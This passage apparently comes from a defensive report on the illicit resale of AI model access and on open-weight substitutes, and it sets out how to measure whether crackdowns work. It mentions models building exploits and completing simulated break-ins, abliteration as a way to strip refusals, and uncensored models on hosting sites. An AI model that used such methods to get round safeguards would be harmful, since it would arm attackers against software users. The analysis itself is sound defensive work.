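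In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 of computing each.

These abilities have not yet led to a visible wave of attacks. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports the researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. This is weak reassurance, because no provider has logs of a privately run model, and victims seldom learn which model an attacker used.

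Even if buyers switch to open-weight models, suppressing the illicit market keeps the newest capabilities from some criminals for a while, because the best open models still trail the best hosted ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders can use that time well, as Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They would lose this head start if stolen accounts gave criminals the same model on the day it came out.

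### How large the gap is

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for overall ability. The best open model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI collects its results for several kinds of task, including the GLM-5.3 results in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates the gap on long tasks.

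| Task | Period | How far open models trail | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall ability | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Overall ability | Average for January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Long tasks, by how long they take a person | September 2026 | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

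The differences between rows partly reflect which tests were used. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an eight-month lag for a model that AISI placed five months behind on short hacking tasks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the public results may understate the gap.

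Open models also fall further behind as attacks get longer. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks but almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step break-in at a company with nobody defending it. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, on the same break-in. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, although it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

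The gap between open-weight and closed models may depend partly on the illicit trade. If Moonshot's alleged copying of Claude helps it keep up, closing the accounts involved would also slow progress on the open-weight models that buyers could switch to. How much the copying helps is unknown.

### What a large open model costs to run

The open models that come closest to Claude are far too big for a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Compressed to half a byte each, those parameters would still take up 1.4 terabytes, the combined memory of about 44 top gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Anyone who wants to run it privately has to rent a cluster of specialised servers and know how to set them up.

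Most users would pay someone else to run an open-weight model. AISI used the prices that developers advertised in July to compare the cost of a simulated attack using 100 million tokens. The attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

A relay that charged the usual 14% of the official rate would sell the Claude run for about $12. At 37%, the highest price in the earlier break-even example, the run would cost about $31. Both prices are lower than GLM-5.2's, and switching to that model would save a customer money only if the relay charged more than 54% of the official rate. DeepSeek was already about 90% cheaper than the relay, so customers who still chose Claude were presumably paying for quality.

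Smaller models are much easier to use. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that can run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models of the previous year. Free programs such as Ollama make them simple to install, although Cisco Talos warns that some downloaded model files contain malware. Talos also reports that limited hardware and fraudulent sellers have led many criminals to misuse mainstream models instead.

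### Who would switch

**A phishing writer** would readily switch to an open-weight model, because a small one can write a convincing email and runs free and privately on a home computer. Rapid7 found that free tools and stolen access were already the usual choices at the cheap end of the criminal market. Suppressing the resale of stolen keys would therefore do little to reduce phishing, but the keys' owners would no longer be billed for phishers' use.

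**An intruder who wants the strongest coding model** would probably use both Claude and GLM-5.3, and lose some capability if the relay selling Claude closed. Claude remains more useful for work that looks innocent, such as understanding a large program or writing ordinary software. For openly malicious steps, an intruder may already do better with GLM-5.3. The Claude that a relay sells still refuses some requests, whereas UK AISI / CAISI tested the American models with the providers' outer safeguards switched off. Higher prices alone won't deter many intruders, because a break-in can earn far more than the model costs.

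No open-weight model fully replaces a stolen account that a provider has vetted for security work, so a defender who can protect only some accounts should start with the vetted ones.

**A developer in an unserved country** can often switch to an open-weight model without losing much. Mozilla concludes that open and closed models are both adequate for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. A programmer in Beijing can also use Kimi or DeepSeek lawfully. Some developers will still pay more for Claude, as Russian buyers do.

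Defenders should welcome this kind of switching because the developer no longer breaks anyone's rules, the relay loses a customer, and the criminals who remain have fewer ordinary requests to hide among.

Sellers can switch too. If a malicious chatbot service loses its stolen keys, its operator can connect the same website to an open model, and Rapid7 reports that some expensive services already claim to run their own models. Customers may barely notice, but the original model's provider will no longer see their requests.

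### What hosts and developers can do

**Model-hosting sites** are the obvious place to start. At the time of the *Consiglieres* study, Hugging Face acted mainly on users' reports, and only 17% of the uncensored models carried its label for material that isn't suitable for every audience. Lin and colleagues want hosts to search for such models themselves.

Their own program could help if people reviewed its results. In testing, it misclassified about 1% of models. Suppose 14,000 of 700,000 models on a site were uncensored. At that error rate, the program would correctly flag about 13,900 and wrongly flag about 6,900 others, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

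Removing uncensored models from Hugging Face would also have less effect than the site's size suggests, because a third of them were already available on at least one of five other sites. Beginners might give up if the best-known site stopped listing them, but a determined user needs to find only one copy. Some of the models also have good uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face itself used GLM-5.2 to respond to a break-in. A host would do better to remove models that people advertise for crime than to remove every model that refuses less often.

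**Rented computing** matters most for the largest models, because few criminals own the hardware to run them. Lin and colleagues suggest that cloud and training companies check the data customers use to modify models. This might catch someone training on a well-known collection of harmful answers, but it would miss abliteration, which needs no such training. Companies also have good reasons not to inspect everything customers run on their servers. They can more easily act on a complaint about a particular website, although its operator can move to another host.

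Cutting off payments may work better against these websites than against relays. Of the 52 web applications in the study, 37 charged a subscription or sold credits. Public websites with customers in Western countries often need card payments. Civitai, for example, lost half its buyers after it could no longer accept cards. But most of the 52 sold role-play, so complaints meant to prevent cybercrime should concentrate on the ten that offered hacking or malicious code.

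**Licence terms** give the owner of a model grounds to complain. A quarter of the uncensored models behind the web applications had licences that barred commercial use, and 25 of the 52 applications broke such a licence. An owner willing to act can use these terms against an identifiable business, but they won't stop an anonymous criminal with a downloaded copy. GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review only from certain companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue, and noze's *GLM-5.3* explains that the licence places almost no restrictions on anyone else.

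**Developers** have the most control before they release a model, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced a two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's parameters, to test and strengthen the safeguards. Later results from Fasano and colleagues suggest that the extra work achieved little, though a longer delay would at least have given defenders more time to fix their software. Governments have not required one. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly leave out open models, and Mozilla notes that Washington considered banning them but decided against it. An American ban would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing in China.

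## Judging whether an intervention worked

A count of closed accounts can't show whether a relay's customers gave up or switched to something else. Defenders need to decide what to measure and start recording it months before they act, because they can't reconstruct old prices and sales once sellers have disappeared.

### Deciding what success means

| Aim | What to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
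| Fewer harmful uses | Confirmed misuse, unauthorised charges to key owners | Nobody discovers most misuse |
| Less access | Orders placed, tokens delivered | Buyers may move to sellers outside the sample |
| Higher prices | Price as a share of the official price | Sellers can lower quality instead |
| Fewer accounts | Pooled accounts working at one time | Each remaining account can carry more traffic |

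Reducing harmful use is the most important aim and the hardest to measure. Researchers who studied booters, the attack-for-hire services, could use decoy servers to count attacks, but there is no equivalent way to count phishing emails written through a relay. Stolen-key resale is easier to evaluate because the victims' bills measure part of the harm.

A defender should write down a specific target in advance. For example, the target might be that orders at 50 chosen relays stay at least 20% below the expected level for eight weeks, and that no more than a quarter of the missing orders reappear elsewhere. Without a target, the defender may be tempted to report whichever number improved. The plan also needs a budget, since McCoy and colleagues argue that an intervention should be judged on its cost to the defender as well as the disruption it causes.

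### Why counts of bans and seizures mislead

Suppose a relay keeps 200 accounts working and the provider bans 10% of them each day, so the relay buys 20 replacements a day. If the provider doubles its ban rate and the relay doubles its purchases, bans rise from 20 to 40 a day while customers still have 200 accounts to use. The relay's costs have risen, but the ban count doesn't show by how much.

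The total number of bans also counts every ban equally, whatever the user lost. 袁 mentions someone who lost a new account within a minute, as well as the user who had kept one for more than a year.

Traffic to seized websites is just as hard to interpret. After booters were seized in December 2022, attacks recovered while traffic to the seized sites stayed low, so measuring only that traffic would have greatly overstated the benefit.

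### Reading the indicators together

**Price** should be recorded as a share of the official price. *What the Middleman Delivers* divides a relay's input and output prices for two models by the corresponding official prices, then averages the four ratios.

Currency mistakes are easy to make. Lenhard describes a package of $3,333 in Anthropic credit that sold for 425 yuan and gives the rate as $0.13 per dollar of credit, but that figure is in yuan. The buyer paid about $60, or less than 2 cents per dollar of credit, so the error makes the package look about seven times as expensive as it was.

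Listed prices can also understate what customers pay. For identical requests, five of the 20 relays in *What the Middleman Delivers* reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of those five, and it charged for the extra tokens. An evaluator should therefore send a fixed set of requests and divide the amount deducted from the account by the official price of the same requests.

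Quality matters too. If a relay charges 14% of the official price and delivers the right model 95% of the time, a customer effectively pays 14.7% for genuine answers. If delivery falls to 70%, the effective price rises to 20%, although the price list hasn't changed. (This treats the substitute's answers as worthless, which is too harsh for easy questions.)

Price says much more when it is combined with sales:

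| Price | Sales | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Supply has become scarcer |
| Down | Down | Demand has weakened |
| Up | Up | Demand has strengthened |
| Down | Up | Supply has become cheaper or more plentiful |

A provider that closes account pools should expect the first pattern. A campaign warning customers that relays read their code should produce the second. If closing a wallet makes paying harder, sales may fall even if the listed price doesn't rise, because buying has become less convenient.

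**Seller survival and time to restore service** should be read together, because the median time to return covers only the sellers that came back. Vu and colleagues found that 25 of the 48 booters seized in the first wave returned, after a median of 19 hours, and all 11 seized in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. Judged by the median alone, the second wave looks more effective. An evaluator should report the share of sellers working again after a day, a week and a month, so that those that never return are counted too.

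**Delivery rates** from test purchases change even without a targeted crackdown. The relay study compared the relays' answers with those of the official models, then repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Seven of the 35 combinations of relay and model gained or lost a warning flag, and six still did when the same statistical correction was applied to both rounds. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this came from changes at the relays and how much from chance. A similar amount of change after an intervention would therefore be weak evidence that it had worked.

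**Complaints** from buyers can show that a service has become unreliable before sales fall. Evaluators need to compare them with the number of orders, since a growing relay will attract more complaints. They also need to check all the other indicators against the **use of substitutes**, which they can track through orders at other relays and traffic to websites that host open-weight models.

### Using a comparison market

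The usual way to estimate the effect of a policy that starts on a known date is an interrupted time series. The evaluator measures an outcome at regular intervals, projects the earlier trend forward, and compares the projection with what happened. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, use it to estimate that hospital admissions for acute heart problems fell by 11% after Italy banned smoking in public places. Their standard model can be written as:

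sales in week t = b₀ + b₁t + b₂X + b₃X(t − t₀)

Here t₀ is the week of the intervention, and X is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The coefficient b₀ is the starting level, b₁ is the weekly trend before the intervention, b₂ is the intervention's immediate effect, and b₃ is the change in the trend.

This model assumes that the old trend would have continued. Holidays alone can make that assumption wrong. The first wave of booter seizures came just before Christmas, and two of the four datasets that Vu and colleagues used also show a significant drop the previous Christmas, when there was no comparable takedown. In one of the four, the weekly count of the type of attack booters commonly use fell about 30%, from roughly 100,000 to 70,000. The coefficient in the researchers' model, which allows for the season and the trend, implies an average fall of only about 16%.

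A comparison market helps rule out explanations that would affect every market. Between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning people there that booters were illegal. *Booting the Booters* compares attacks on British and American targets. The trend in Britain fell from 3.2 to almost zero (−0.1), while the trend in the United States, where the adverts didn't appear, rose from 5.3 to 6.8. A worldwide decline in booters can't explain that difference.

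With two markets, the evaluator can model the gap between them:

gap in week t = ln(sales in target market) − ln(sales in comparison market)

With logarithms, the gap measures relative sales, so the markets can differ in size. If the gap changes by g after the intervention, the estimated proportional effect on sales is eᵍ − 1.

*Are We in Control?* (Manca, Mackay and Lewsey, 2026) tested several ways of using a comparison group on simulated data. Modelling the difference between the intervention and comparison series was among the most reliable. Models without a comparison group did not account for a shock that hit both groups, and their estimates were off by about half the true effect.

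The method still assumes that the gap would have kept following its earlier path. In the simulations, a standard test for diverging trends often missed them when the series was short and noisy. With 24 time points, it detected them only about a quarter of the time. Allowing the trend to curve made the estimates more robust, but mainly in longer series. Six months of weekly sales data before an intervention is therefore a bare minimum, and a year or more is much better.

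Neighbouring weeks also tend to resemble each other, so a model that treats them as independent will seem more certain than it should.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues insist on choosing the expected shape of the effect in advance, such as a lasting or temporary drop, because choosing the best-fitting shape afterwards makes it easy to mistake a random dip for an effect. The booter studies didn't fully follow this advice. *Booting the Booters* looked for unusual drops and then matched them to police actions, while Vu and colleagues tried different start and end dates. Their estimates of how long effects lasted may therefore be somewhat too long. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) provides some reassurance, because it also found a temporary fall after the 2018 seizures, using separate data from an internet exchange and two internet providers.

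### A constructed example

Suppose wallet companies close the accounts of 50 relays selling Claude in China. An evaluator estimates weekly orders from order numbers and, for comparison, tracks relays serving Russia, which sell the same models but don't use those wallets. All the figures are invented.

In the 26 weeks before the closures, the Chinese relays average 10,000 orders a week and the Russian relays average 4,000, and the gap shows no trend. Chinese orders are usually 2.5 times Russian orders, and the ratio stays between 2.3 and 2.7. Shortly after the closures, Anthropic releases a popular new model.

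| Week after closure | Chinese orders | Russian orders | Expected Chinese orders | Missing orders | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,100 | 4,200 | 10,500 | 5,400 | −51% |
| 2 | 6,200 | 4,400 | 11,000 | 4,800 | −44% |
| 3 | 7,600 | 4,500 | 11,250 | 3,650 | −32% |
| 4 | 8,600 | 4,400 | 11,000 | 2,400 | −22% |
| 5 | 9,500 | 4,300 | 10,750 | 1,250 | −12% |
| 6 | 10,400 | 4,400 | 11,000 | 600 | −5% |

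The expected number is 2.5 times that week's Russian orders. In the first week, the gap changes by ln(5,100/4,200) − ln(2.5) = −0.72, so the actual number is 51% below the expected number (e^(−0.72) − 1 = −0.51).

By week four the effect is less than half its original size. The 5% shortfall in week six is within the normal variation of about 8%, so the evaluator should report a disruption of roughly five weeks.

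Over six weeks, there were 18,100 fewer orders than expected. Comparing orders with the old average of 10,000 would have given a shortfall of only 12,600, because the new model increased demand and hid part of the effect.

If the intervention cost $50,000, the defender paid about $2.80 for each missing order. The 18,100 missing orders equal 1.66 weeks of expected sales, so the defender paid about $30,000 for the equivalent of one week with no sales.

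Now suppose that Chinese relays outside the sample, which take cryptocurrency, gained 7,000 more orders than expected. The net loss is then 11,100 orders, and the cost of preventing a week's worth of sales rises to about $49,000. The evaluator should also keep counting orders for another month or two, because postponed purchases would push them above the expected level once payment is easy again.

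### What can break the comparison

**New models** are a problem for comparing markets if one market gets them sooner or wants them more. Chinese customers who mainly buy Claude for coding may react strongly to a better coding model, while Russian customers who use it for writing may hardly notice.

**Official price changes** alter the price indicator even if sellers do nothing. If Anthropic halved its prices, a relay that still charged 14 cents for use that had officially cost $1 would go from 14% to 28% of the official price. The evaluator should therefore also record the relay's price in yuan.

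When several interventions happen close together, their effects may be impossible to separate. In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about relays, and an American order took two Claude models offline until the end of the month. In early July, Chang reported that Anthropic was stepping up detection of indirect access from China. Anthropic widened enforcement again in August and September. An evaluator who saw relay sales drop that summer couldn't have confidently attributed the drop to any one of these actions.

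There can also be a crackdown in the comparison market. Anthropic's restrictions on Russian users in November 2026 could have sent many of them to relays. That would have raised the expected sales in the example and made the Chinese wallet closures look more effective than they were.

**When sellers move to private channels**, sales can appear to collapse. A relay that stops accepting new customers disappears from the sample even though it still serves old ones. Sellers who screen out test buyers cause a similar problem. One software seller refused 24 of the 25 orders that McCoy and colleagues placed. Evaluators should keep some older customer accounts active and record a refused order as "unknown" instead of counting the seller as closed.

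Staggering an intervention avoids many of these difficulties. A provider that has identified 100 account pools could close a random half now and the rest two weeks later, then compare the relays that depend on each half. *Implementing Germ Defence digital behaviour change intervention via all primary care practices* similarly compared weekly illness counts at doctors' practices with and without the programme. The provider should immediately close any pools containing stolen keys instead of including them in the experiment.

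### Signs of failure

Faster rebranding suggests that sellers have learned to prepare. The median time from registering a new web address to having a working site fell from eight hours in the first wave of booter seizures to two hours in the second.

A crackdown that removes only weak sellers can leave the market concentrated in a few stronger ones. After the 2018 booter seizures, one survivor ended up with about 60% of the market. That makes the market more vulnerable to the next action, as *Booting the Booters* points out, but only if somebody can reach the survivor. After the 2022 seizures, however, the two largest booters stayed about the same size, and most of the recovery came from small newcomers.

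If an intervention pushes sellers toward riskier sources of accounts, it may appear to work while harming other people. Providers should track what share of banned pooled accounts ran on free credits, disputed cards or logins stolen from real customers. If tighter credit rules cut farmed accounts by 1,000 but stolen ones rise by 300, the thefts may do more harm to the 300 victims than the farmed accounts did to the provider.

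Harm to lawful users is easy to miss because many never appeal. A provider could ask reviewers who don't know the original decision to re-examine a random sample of bans. If 20 of 500 were mistakes, a campaign that closed 100,000 accounts probably closed about 4,000 of them wrongly. Evaluators should also check who has stopped using relays, since sales may have fallen mostly because students and researchers gave up.

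### Sharing the data

No single organisation has all the data needed to judge whether an intervention worked. AI providers would need to share weekly figures on pooled accounts, including how long they lasted, how they were funded and how many tokens they used. They would also have to disclose when they changed their detection methods, since better detection can look like more abuse. Payment companies could report when they closed a seller's account, how soon the same person opened another, and how much money the seller received each week before and after the closure. Researchers could contribute prices and the results of test purchases.

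Most of this can be shared as weekly totals without customers' names, but some data will be too sensitive to publish. Vu and colleagues deposited their data with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which handles the paperwork and shares data with other researchers under a licence. An AI provider could use a similar arrangement to let outsiders check its claims.

Police can also use a takedown to collect data. When they seized the booters, they redirected the sites' web addresses to a page run by the researchers, who could then see how many people kept trying to visit. About a quarter of the visiting IP addresses had tried more than one seized booter, which suggests that many customers already knew of alternatives.

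Copying this for a relay would be riskier because customers' software would keep sending prompts, source code and keys to the seized address, just as some customers' programs kept calling seized booters for months. The server should, where possible, refuse each request before receiving its contents, and it should record only that someone tried to connect.

### Rules for test purchases

An ethics board and a lawyer should approve any test purchases first. McCoy and colleagues' institution approved their purchases, and the researchers judged that the study was worth the few thousand dollars it gave sellers. A sensible plan is to set a spending limit, buy the smallest amount available and stop when more purchases would no longer change the conclusion.

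Test purchases from sellers of stolen keys need a stricter rule because every test request adds to a victim's bill. Investigators should avoid using such a service unless the provider or key owner has agreed and will cover the charge. Often they don't need to buy access, since a provider can identify the key from its own records.

The requests should be harmless and contain only invented data. *What the Middleman Delivers* never ran commands that a relay sent back or tried to get past access restrictions. It also kept the relays' names and full logs private, which prevents buyers from using the results to choose a relay. Vu and colleagues paraphrased forum posts so that readers couldn't search for the people who wrote them.

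Secrecy makes results harder to check, so a trusted third party should be able to inspect the original records. Investigators should also publish the target they set beforehand and report when they missed it. If only successful crackdowns are published, other defenders will keep using methods that don't work.
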